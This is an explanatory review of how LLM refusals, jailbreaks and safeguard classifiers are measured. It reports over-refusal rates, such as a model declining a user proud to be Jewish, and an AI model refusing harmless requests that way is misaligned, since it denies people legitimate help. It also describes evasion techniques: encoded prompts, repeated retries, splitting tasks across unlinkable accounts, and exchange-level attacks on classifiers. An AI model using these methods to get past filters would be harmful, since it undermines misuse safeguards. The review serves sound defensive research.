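Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models from the same developer behave similarly across generations. Their Qwen results fit this claim, but on OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts, while its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 3.67%. Anyone choosing a model would do better to test the exact version than to rely on results for another version.

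An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

The audit is only indirect evidence on weapons or cyberattacks, because much of the harm it measures is hateful text, it covers no commercial models, and it uses harmful prompts without jailbreaks.

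### Rewording a harmless request

All of these benchmarks score each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a model would have answered the same request if it were worded differently, as OpenAI's o3 did with the fireworks question.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this with 2,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and two similar sets. They generated five rewordings of each, discarded those that strayed too far from the original or looked too dangerous, and kept about 10,000 prompts. They then compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. Each comparison gets a score:

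score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the distance between the model's numerical codes for the words in the two prompts. The probability shift is the difference in the probability the model assigns to each word, and the perplexity contrast is the difference in how predictable each whole prompt is to the model. A refusal counts as confused if the prompt's average score is at least 0.75.

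The study's clearest contrast is between Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, so an ordinary benchmark would score them about the same. But 40.88% of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's. At least on this measure, a model can also refuse more often and still be more consistent. OpenAI's o3 refused 8.15% of the prompts and its older GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 6.29%, but 29.7% of o3's refusals counted as confused, compared with 41.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

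The difference between Mistral and Qwen is less dramatic than it looks in the percentages. Their average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and the cut-off of 0.75 lies just above the first, so a small difference in scores becomes a hundredfold difference in rates. The score is also an indirect measure of inconsistent refusal. It records how differently the model processes two similar prompts, one refused and one answered, and that could reflect a real difference in meaning, since the test for whether a rewording kept the original meaning was fairly loose. A count of how many of the 2,000 requests were refused in one wording and answered in another would have been easier to interpret.

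Still, the study identifies inconsistency across wordings, which a single-prompt score misses. For example, two models might each receive 100 harmless requests in six wordings and refuse 30 of the 600 prompts, or 5%. The first model refuses all six wordings of five requests, so its users can't get help with those subjects at all. The second refuses one wording of each of 30 requests, so its users can usually get an answer by rephrasing. A benchmark with one wording per request gives both models an expected score of 5%. If the second model is equally erratic with harmful requests, which the study did not test, an attacker could also succeed by rephrasing.

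### What an attack success rate counts

Papers that present a new jailbreak often report attack success rates close to 100%. These rates are a poor guide to how dangerous the jailbreak is, for several reasons.

One is that the rate often covers many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a common version counts a harmful request as a success if any of up to K responses passes the grader. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

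P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts, although the attack itself is no better. A patient attacker can try 90 times, so the higher figure is legitimate, but it can't be compared with a single-attempt rate. The formula also ignores that real attackers learn from their failures.

Some models give harmful answers even without a jailbreak, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests each harmful prompt with and without one. If a model gives unsafe answers to 30% of the plain prompts and 35% of the jailbroken ones, the jailbreak's success rate is 35%, but it has added only 5 percentage points.

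Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, and the grader recognises 90% of those but also marks 5% of the harmless responses as harmful. The measured rate is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that these error rates can differ between models and between jailbreaks, so even a comparison under identical conditions may mislead. It cites a finding from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, that success rates fall when models write longer responses. Extra text doesn't usually make a harmful answer harmless, so the grader probably makes different mistakes on long responses.

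A published attack success rate can also be too low. Many jailbreaks have settings that an attacker can vary, and a rate for one setting may miss a version that works much better. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report the spread of results over those settings. Standard sets of harmful prompts have gaps too. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models harmful texts to translate and got harmful output about half the time, though in such cases the user already has the dangerous text.

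A jailbreak benchmark can overstate danger by counting useless answers as successes. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) argued that inventors of jailbreaks often exaggerate how well they work. Earlier graders tended to check whether the model had complied, so a vague or wrong answer could count as a full success. StrongREJECT uses prompts that call for specific harmful information and scores how much useful information the response contains. Its scores agreed with human judgments better than those of earlier automated graders, which had significantly overstated how effective jailbreaks were.

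Souly and colleagues traced the discrepancy to an unexpected effect. Jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. Adding a jailbreak lowered scores even on ordinary exam questions. But their main measure relied on a language model to judge harmful answers, and such a model may lack the information needed to assess whether instructions would work.

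### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions related to biosecurity and 1,000 school mathematics problems, made models refuse them, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. Because the questions have correct answers, nobody has to judge whether a bomb recipe would work. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbroken model loses:

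tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. This separates how often the attack gets an answer from how accurate the answers are.

The researchers made the models refuse in three ways. They either instructed Meta's Llama 3.1 models not to answer questions on the subject or trained them further on examples of refusal. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded the math problems to sound criminal, such as by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb. Because odd wording could itself cause errors, they also made a control version about unicorns and other harmless things, and kept only the problems the model solved in that form.

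The eight kinds of jailbreak tested differed widely in how much they reduced the models' accuracy. Some barely reduced it, which shows that the training or instruction to refuse had not itself damaged the models' abilities. The largest reduction in mathematical accuracy was 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, but the worst jailbreak cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The largest losses came from methods in which a second model rewrites the request. On the criminal-sounding problems, two jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

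A jailbreak's success rate had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy. Two methods with similar success rates could differ greatly in how useful their answers were, so success rate alone can't rank them by danger. The loss of accuracy did not rise steadily with the difficulty of the mathematics, or shrink as the Llama models grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

A person who lacks the knowledge to do something dangerous would also struggle to notice a wrong answer. In one example from the study, the jailbroken model explained its reasoning in full but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. An error like that in a long procedure could make the whole attempt fail.

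This protection has weakened in newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the measurement at Anthropic on five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of posing the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) with maximum reasoning.

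Much of the improvement comes from being able to read disguised text. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the question into some kind of code. Stronger models could decode it and work on the actual question, but weaker models often couldn't.

The two studies used different attacks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that larger models did no better. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates, not the methods in which a second model rewrites the request, which had caused the heaviest losses in 2025. They therefore did not test whether those methods still do as much damage in newer models.

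The average also covers many jailbreaks that would fail in practice, because most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the one that evaded them best, an automated attack. Versions of that attack that evaded the classifier more successfully did not reduce accuracy further. On this evidence, a skilled attacker can evade filters without getting much worse answers, even though developers had some reason to hope that stronger filters would force attackers into clumsier methods that degrade the answers.

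Jailbroken models still lose some performance on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step biology task, selected jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. A weapons project would be more like that task than like a multiple-choice test, so jailbroken models may still be less useful for one than the 7.7% figure implies. But the evidence comes from one company's models and from harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on such losses when arguing that a model is safe to release.

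## The arithmetic of a filter's threshold

A jailbroken model can keep most of its accuracy, so it matters a great deal how many harmful requests the safeguard classifier stops and how many legitimate ones it stops along with them. Both numbers depend partly on the threshold the developer sets for the classifier's scores, which run from 0 to 1 in the examples below.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

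To see what a threshold does, testers run the classifier on requests they already know to be harmful or legitimate. The table gives results for an older and a newer classifier, and most of its numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Older: harmful caught | Older: legitimate blocked | Newer: harmful caught | Newer: legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.02% | 85% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.10% | 95% | 0.05% |
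| 0.2 | 95% | 0.38% | 99% | 0.20% |

Only the rates of 0.38% and 0.05% are real. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports them as the shares of customers' requests that two generations of Anthropic's classifiers refused.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful requests caught against the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves a classifier along its own curve. If the developer lowers the newer classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, it catches 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, but it also blocks four times as many legitimate ones.

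A better classifier has a higher curve. Replacing the older classifier at a threshold of 0.2 with the newer one at 0.5 keeps the catch rate at 95% and cuts wrongful blocks from 0.38% to 0.05%. By giving up some of that reduction, the developer could catch more misuse and still block fewer legitimate users than before.

Cunningham and colleagues compared an older pair of classifiers with a new one that reads each answer together with the request. They set both systems to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair in 695,000 attempts and 2 in the new classifier in 226,000. On customers' traffic, the share of requests refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Moving a threshold can't reduce both errors, so this points to a better classifier, although the difference in weaknesses could be due to chance because testers found only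 two in the new one.

### What each error costs

The best point on the curve depends on how bad each error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that a request is harmful with probability p, that a false negative costs C_FN and a false positive costs C_FP, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

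(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to the form given in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020):

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the system should block a request whenever harm is more likely than not. The next table shows how far the threshold moves when one error is worse than the other. The weights are invented, and refusing one legitimate request has a weight of 1.

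| What a missed request would provide | C_FN | Block if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| An insulting poem | 1 | 50% |
| Help with a small fraud | 99 | 1% |
| A key step towards a weapon of mass destruction | 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| A similar step that any good library already explains | 9 | 10% |

For the weapon, the rule justifies blocking a request with a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Developers who keep a safety margin follow the same logic.

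The threshold rises again in the last row because C_FN should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, and an answer freely available elsewhere gives an attacker little uplift. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure risk the same way in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI assistant.

C_FP depends on what the system does with a flagged request. A fallback answer from a weaker model usually harms a legitimate user less than a refusal, so it justifies a lower threshold. Closing the user's account does far more harm and needs a much higher threshold. A developer can therefore use several thresholds for the same score and vary them by subject.

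### Rare attackers among millions of users

The threshold is hard to set well because very few users are attackers. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests. The filter makes 9.5 correct blocks on an average day. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests, so only 0.19% of all blocks are correct. At a rate of 0.38%, it blocks about 38,000, and the correct share falls to 0.025%, or one block in 4,000.

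The general formula for the correct share, where b is the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), t is the share of harmful requests caught and f is the false positive rate, is

P(harmful | blocked) = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful only from 0.19% to 0.20%. Halving the false positives would almost double it. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance.

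A filter can be worth having even if nearly all the requests it blocks are legitimate. At 0.05%, the filter refuses about 530 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if the harmful request could lead to mass deaths, but not if it could lead to an insulting poem.

This average does not show how many more legitimate requests a stricter threshold blocks for each extra harmful one it stops. On the same invented traffic, the newer classifier in the first table catches 8.5 harmful requests a day at a threshold of 0.9 and wrongly blocks 1,000 legitimate ones, or about 118 for each catch. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 stops one more harmful request a day and blocks 4,000 more legitimate ones. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops another 0.4 harmful requests a day and blocks another 15,000 legitimate ones, or 37,500 for each extra catch. With the invented costs above, this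 last step would be worthwhile for the weapon but not for the fraud.

The same figures show why a developer can't simply use the classifier's score as p. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, points out that the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases. If scores are calibrated, 70% of the requests that score 0.7 are harmful. In the example, only about one in 4,000 requests that score between 0.5 and 0.9 is harmful. Scores can easily be this miscalibrated when a developer trains a classifier on data with a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic. The classifier may still rank requests well, but the developer has to work out separately how likely harm is at each score.

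### An attacker who keeps trying

So far each harmful request has had one chance to get through, but an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds 4.4% of the time, a rate Anthropic measured for an early version of its classifiers, the earlier formula for independent attempts gives

P(at least one success in 50 tries) = 1 − 0.956^50 ≈ 0.89

A filter that stops more than 95% of tries would stop only about one such attacker in ten.

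Real attempts are not independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, presents curves based on this formula as purely hypothetical because results differ between near-copies of one prompt, varied prompts, and attacks that adapt to failure.

Some requests are also much easier to get past a filter than others. In the extreme case, 4.4% of harmful requests would always succeed and the rest never would, and 50 tries would achieve no more than one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model less extreme cases by assuming that each request has its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly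 in proportion to

N^(−α)

This is much slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula. If the average is still 4.4% and α is set at 0.4 for illustration, at least one of 50 tries would succeed for about 54% of requests, and at least one of 1,000 tries for about 85%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success rates after 1,000 tries. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that results on the first try poorly predict results on later ones. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

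Their model still leaves out attackers who learn from each refusal. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it on new questions instead of relying on luck each time. Without one, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries at each question has an 89% chance of getting any given answer, but would get all the answers for a project that needs ten only about a third of the time.

Account bans limit how many tries an attacker gets from each account. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the attacker has about a 20% chance of success per account and needs ten accounts to make 50 tries. The ban changes almost nothing if new accounts are free and instant, but if each takes a day to obtain, the nine extra accounts add nine days. Clymer and colleagues propose counting bans as added time. One team of testers measures how long it takes to get round the identity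 checks, and another measures how long it takes to evade the filters. The developer adds the two times and compares the total with how long a novice would be willing to spend on an attack.

Bans also have a base-rate problem. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, a legitimate user who sends 100 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. If false alarms were independent, waiting for a third alarm would protect nearly all legitimate users, since only about one in 50,000 would reach three within 100 requests. But a toxicologist may ask alarming questions all day and reach three much sooner than other users.

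### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

The cost rule judges each request separately, so it fails when the harm comes only from combining several answers. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that a user can split a harmful task into questions that a filter should allow, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers. For example, a harmful program may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. Lowering the threshold far enough to block every function would also block everyone who needs those functions for legitimate work.

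The argument assumes that the user knows which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Someone with little scientific training who wants to build a weapon may know neither, so the method helps them less than it helps an expert. This protection is weaker if a language model can do the planning, and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects.

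That paper also offers a way to measure the danger of answers that are harmless one by one. It compares how strongly the attacker believes in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after talking to the model:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

A rise in the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% is ninefold, as is a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, but the first leaks a hundred times more because it leaves the attacker nearly certain. To guarantee safety, a defence has to limit the expected leakage over the whole series of answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such limit makes the model less useful, because legitimate users want some of the same information. The proof applies to defences that offer a guarantee, and a developer that accepts some risk can give up less usefulness. The loss should also be smaller in subjects where harmful and ordinary questions overlap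 little.

One response is to give the filter a memory. *TwinGate* (2026), which presents such a defence, cites evidence that filters without memory make both errors, missing harmful aims that users spread over several requests and flagging legitimate tasks with many steps.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests across accounts. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together to determine whether they belong to one attack. In simulated traffic, the monitor had a better trade-off curve than one that read each conversation alone. It detected attacks about 30% earlier and added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks,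 because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations had ten or a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, while the hypothetical service above has a million legitimate requests for each harmful one. The benefit on a real service could therefore be much smaller.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, asked what even an ideal monitor could do if attackers spread their questions across accounts that the service can't link, then combine the answers elsewhere. When the attacker follows a fixed plan and never retries, the result depends on the legitimate users who want the same pieces of information. If they use long-standing accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the service can be strict with new accounts and wrongly block few legitimate users. If legitimate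 users also arrive through new accounts that look the same, extra protection always blocks more of them.

The researchers prove that if attackers can see which requests pass and keep trying, their chance of success approaches certainty under any small, fixed limit on wrongful blocks. They then tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for parts of those tasks. A defence could block at most 1% of those legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. In one comparison, an attacker who learned only from which requests passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, against 47.2% for one with a fixed plan. The limits were fairly generous, since 0.5% is ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse.

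The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The monitor built by Brown and colleagues works because the pieces of an attack often contain signs of their common purpose. Sun and colleagues remove most of that advantage by comparing the pieces with legitimate requests for the same things. Their proof about retries assumes that attackers can keep sending requests through new identities, so it doesn't apply to a service that makes new accounts expensive or can reliably tell who is behind them.

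### Filters weaker than the model

Other theoretical results apply even to a single request. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) use Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A filter therefore can't recognise every harmful program. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real computers, but checking what a program does is difficult in practice too.

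The researchers also show that a filter which reads only the model's output can't always recognise harmful text that the model has disguised in a way the user can reverse. In the worst case, a filter required to be certain has to block everything or nothing. This result requires a model that disguises the text accurately and a filter with no information about the method. The proof does not cover filters that read the request and answer together, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, or filters that read the model's activations. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and add access controls and user monitoring.

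Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a filter much faster than the model can't catch every harmful prompt. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. An attacker could in principle hide a harmful request in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof makes precise a doubt that Wei and colleagues raised in 2023 about filters much weaker than the models they protect.

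The result depends on a type of cryptographic assumption that is widely used but unproven. It also shows only that filtering fails for at least one possible language model, which the researchers construct to find hidden puzzles, solve them and follow the instructions inside. They admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that theoretical weaknesses that seemed artificial have later led to real attacks in cryptography. Still, the proof does not establish that any deployed model behaves this way, or how often a real filter would miss a harmful request.

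A second proof concerns filters that check answers. It applies where harm is very hard to recognise from the text, and it holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that filtering is easy when harmful answers are easy to recognise, so the result matters less for a filter that looks for explicit weapon instructions.

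Both proofs assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Linear probes use little compute but do read those internals, so the proofs don't cover them, though probes may still be unreliable.

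## Tests of safeguard classifiers

Applying the threshold arithmetic to a real service requires knowing how many attacks its filter stops and how many ordinary requests it blocks. Anthropic has published both figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI has published less about its biology monitors.

### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter whose training starts from a constitution, a plain-English document listing what the filter should block and what it should allow. In the chemical weapons version, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products. The researchers found the allowed list essential for limiting wrongful refusals. To cover a new danger, the developer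 rewrites the lists and retrains the filter.

Next, a language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers expand the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they add harmless requests collected from contractors, so that the filter also trains on plenty of ordinary text.

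They use this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request, and it also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier updates its score after every token of the answer, estimating how likely it is that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. By the end of training, its estimate at token t is the highest score so far:

p(t) = max(s(1), s(2), …, s(t))

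where s(k) is the raw score at token k. This matches how the filter works in use, because once a score has crossed the threshold and stopped the answer, a lower score later can't restart it. But only the highest-scoring token then affects the training, which can make it unstable. The researchers therefore begin by scoring each token separately and move gradually to the maximum.

The researchers set the thresholds for a later version by capping false positives, for example at half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Within those caps, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks, rather than assigning a weight to each kind of error.

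### Which number comes from which test

Anthropic's best-known figures from 2025 don't all describe the same system.

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 183 active testers, over 3,000 hours, ten questions | No universal jailbreak |
| The same prototype | Traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service | About 44% refused |
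| Later version covering chemical weapons | 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| The same later version | 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| The same later version | Estimated cost on a sample of Claude.ai traffic | 23.7% more compute |
| Public challenge on chemical weapons | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours, eight questions | Four people got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

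A filter that refuses 44% of traffic is useless as a product. The 3,000 hours of testing therefore show that a very strict filter can hold out against skilled attackers, but they provide little evidence about a filter that customers would tolerate.

In that first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much important detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, and nine reports passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report passed on more than five.

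The testers did best by exploiting the grading. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others obtained very long answers that gained points simply by being long. Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted. A programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a complete success. A real attacker could use such an error too, so a test of the classifier alone would miss part of the risk.

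The drop from 86% to 4.4% comes from an automated test of the later version. The prompts applied combinations of attack techniques to ten requests about chemical weapons. The researchers left out prompts that didn't produce a harmful answer even from a model without safeguards, and they included techniques that the classifiers had not been trained on. But the list of prompts was fixed, so the test gives little evidence about how the classifiers would perform against a persistent attacker, who can change approach after a refusal.

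The 0.38-point rise in refusals is about 19 conversations in 5,000. Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be close to zero or much higher. The figure also covers only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with the prototype's wider list of forbidden subjects and measured a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The longer list seems to cause several times as many wrongful refusals.

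The public challenge ran for a week in February 2025. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and a second to be borderline. Nearly 14,000 people tried the challenge, but the participant count of 339 includes only those who got past the first question. According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

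Anthropic argues that the challenge its classifiers lost was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses. The first difference matters, because participants needed at least 40 rounds of grading to get past the sixth question. However, the challenge lasted only a week, and a real attacker can take longer.

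### Reading the answer together with the request

The original design can miss some attacks because one classifier reads only the request and the other only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds. In one, the attacker scatters the pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent text. In the other, the model words its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request. Both kinds make the model less accurate, by varying amounts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers worry that attackers will find versions that reduce accuracy less.

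The proposed remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then repeatedly rereads it together with the answer as the answer is written. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair of classifiers. Four of these gave answers to all eight target questions with at least half of the unguarded model's detail, and they took 27 hours to find on average. Testers found two weaknesses in the exchange classifier, only one of which did as much, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair because a larger model had to read every answer.

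To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the larger one, which makes the decision. Since a flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, the first classifier can raise many false alarms without disrupting users. This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Much of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier, which by itself cut compute by a factor of three.

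### A probe as the first filter

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects. At each token, the probe computes

p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

Here a(t) is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

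Training such a probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and harmful exchanges usually begin harmlessly. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one then gives dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph. The researchers therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score the opening as harmless without being penalised in training. They also average the raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

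On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. The two together did clearly better than either alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the Haiku classifier miss different attacks and are less likely to fail together when stacked. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

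In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the decision rests on a weighted sum of their raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The table compares the four designs. Cunningham and colleagues count a weakness as serious if a single attack gets the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gives.

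| Design | Compute (oldest design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The advertised 40-fold reduction in compute compares the last design with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the oldest design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added compute is roughly 1% of that used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system.

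The evidence for better protection is weaker. In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average. If the attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance, even at that rate. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions since testing the two earlier designs, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

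Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gave. The one serious weakness must therefore have yielded answers to six or seven. They elsewhere define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a subject, so six out of eight would qualify. The system withheld something, but an attacker using this method would have got most of what the test asked for.

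The cascade's history is another reason for caution. No participant in Anthropic's reward programme found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight of the programme's questions in similar detail to an unguarded model's. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What the refusal rate leaves out

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The system ran as a shadow deployment, scoring real requests without acting on them. Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original system's 0.38%.

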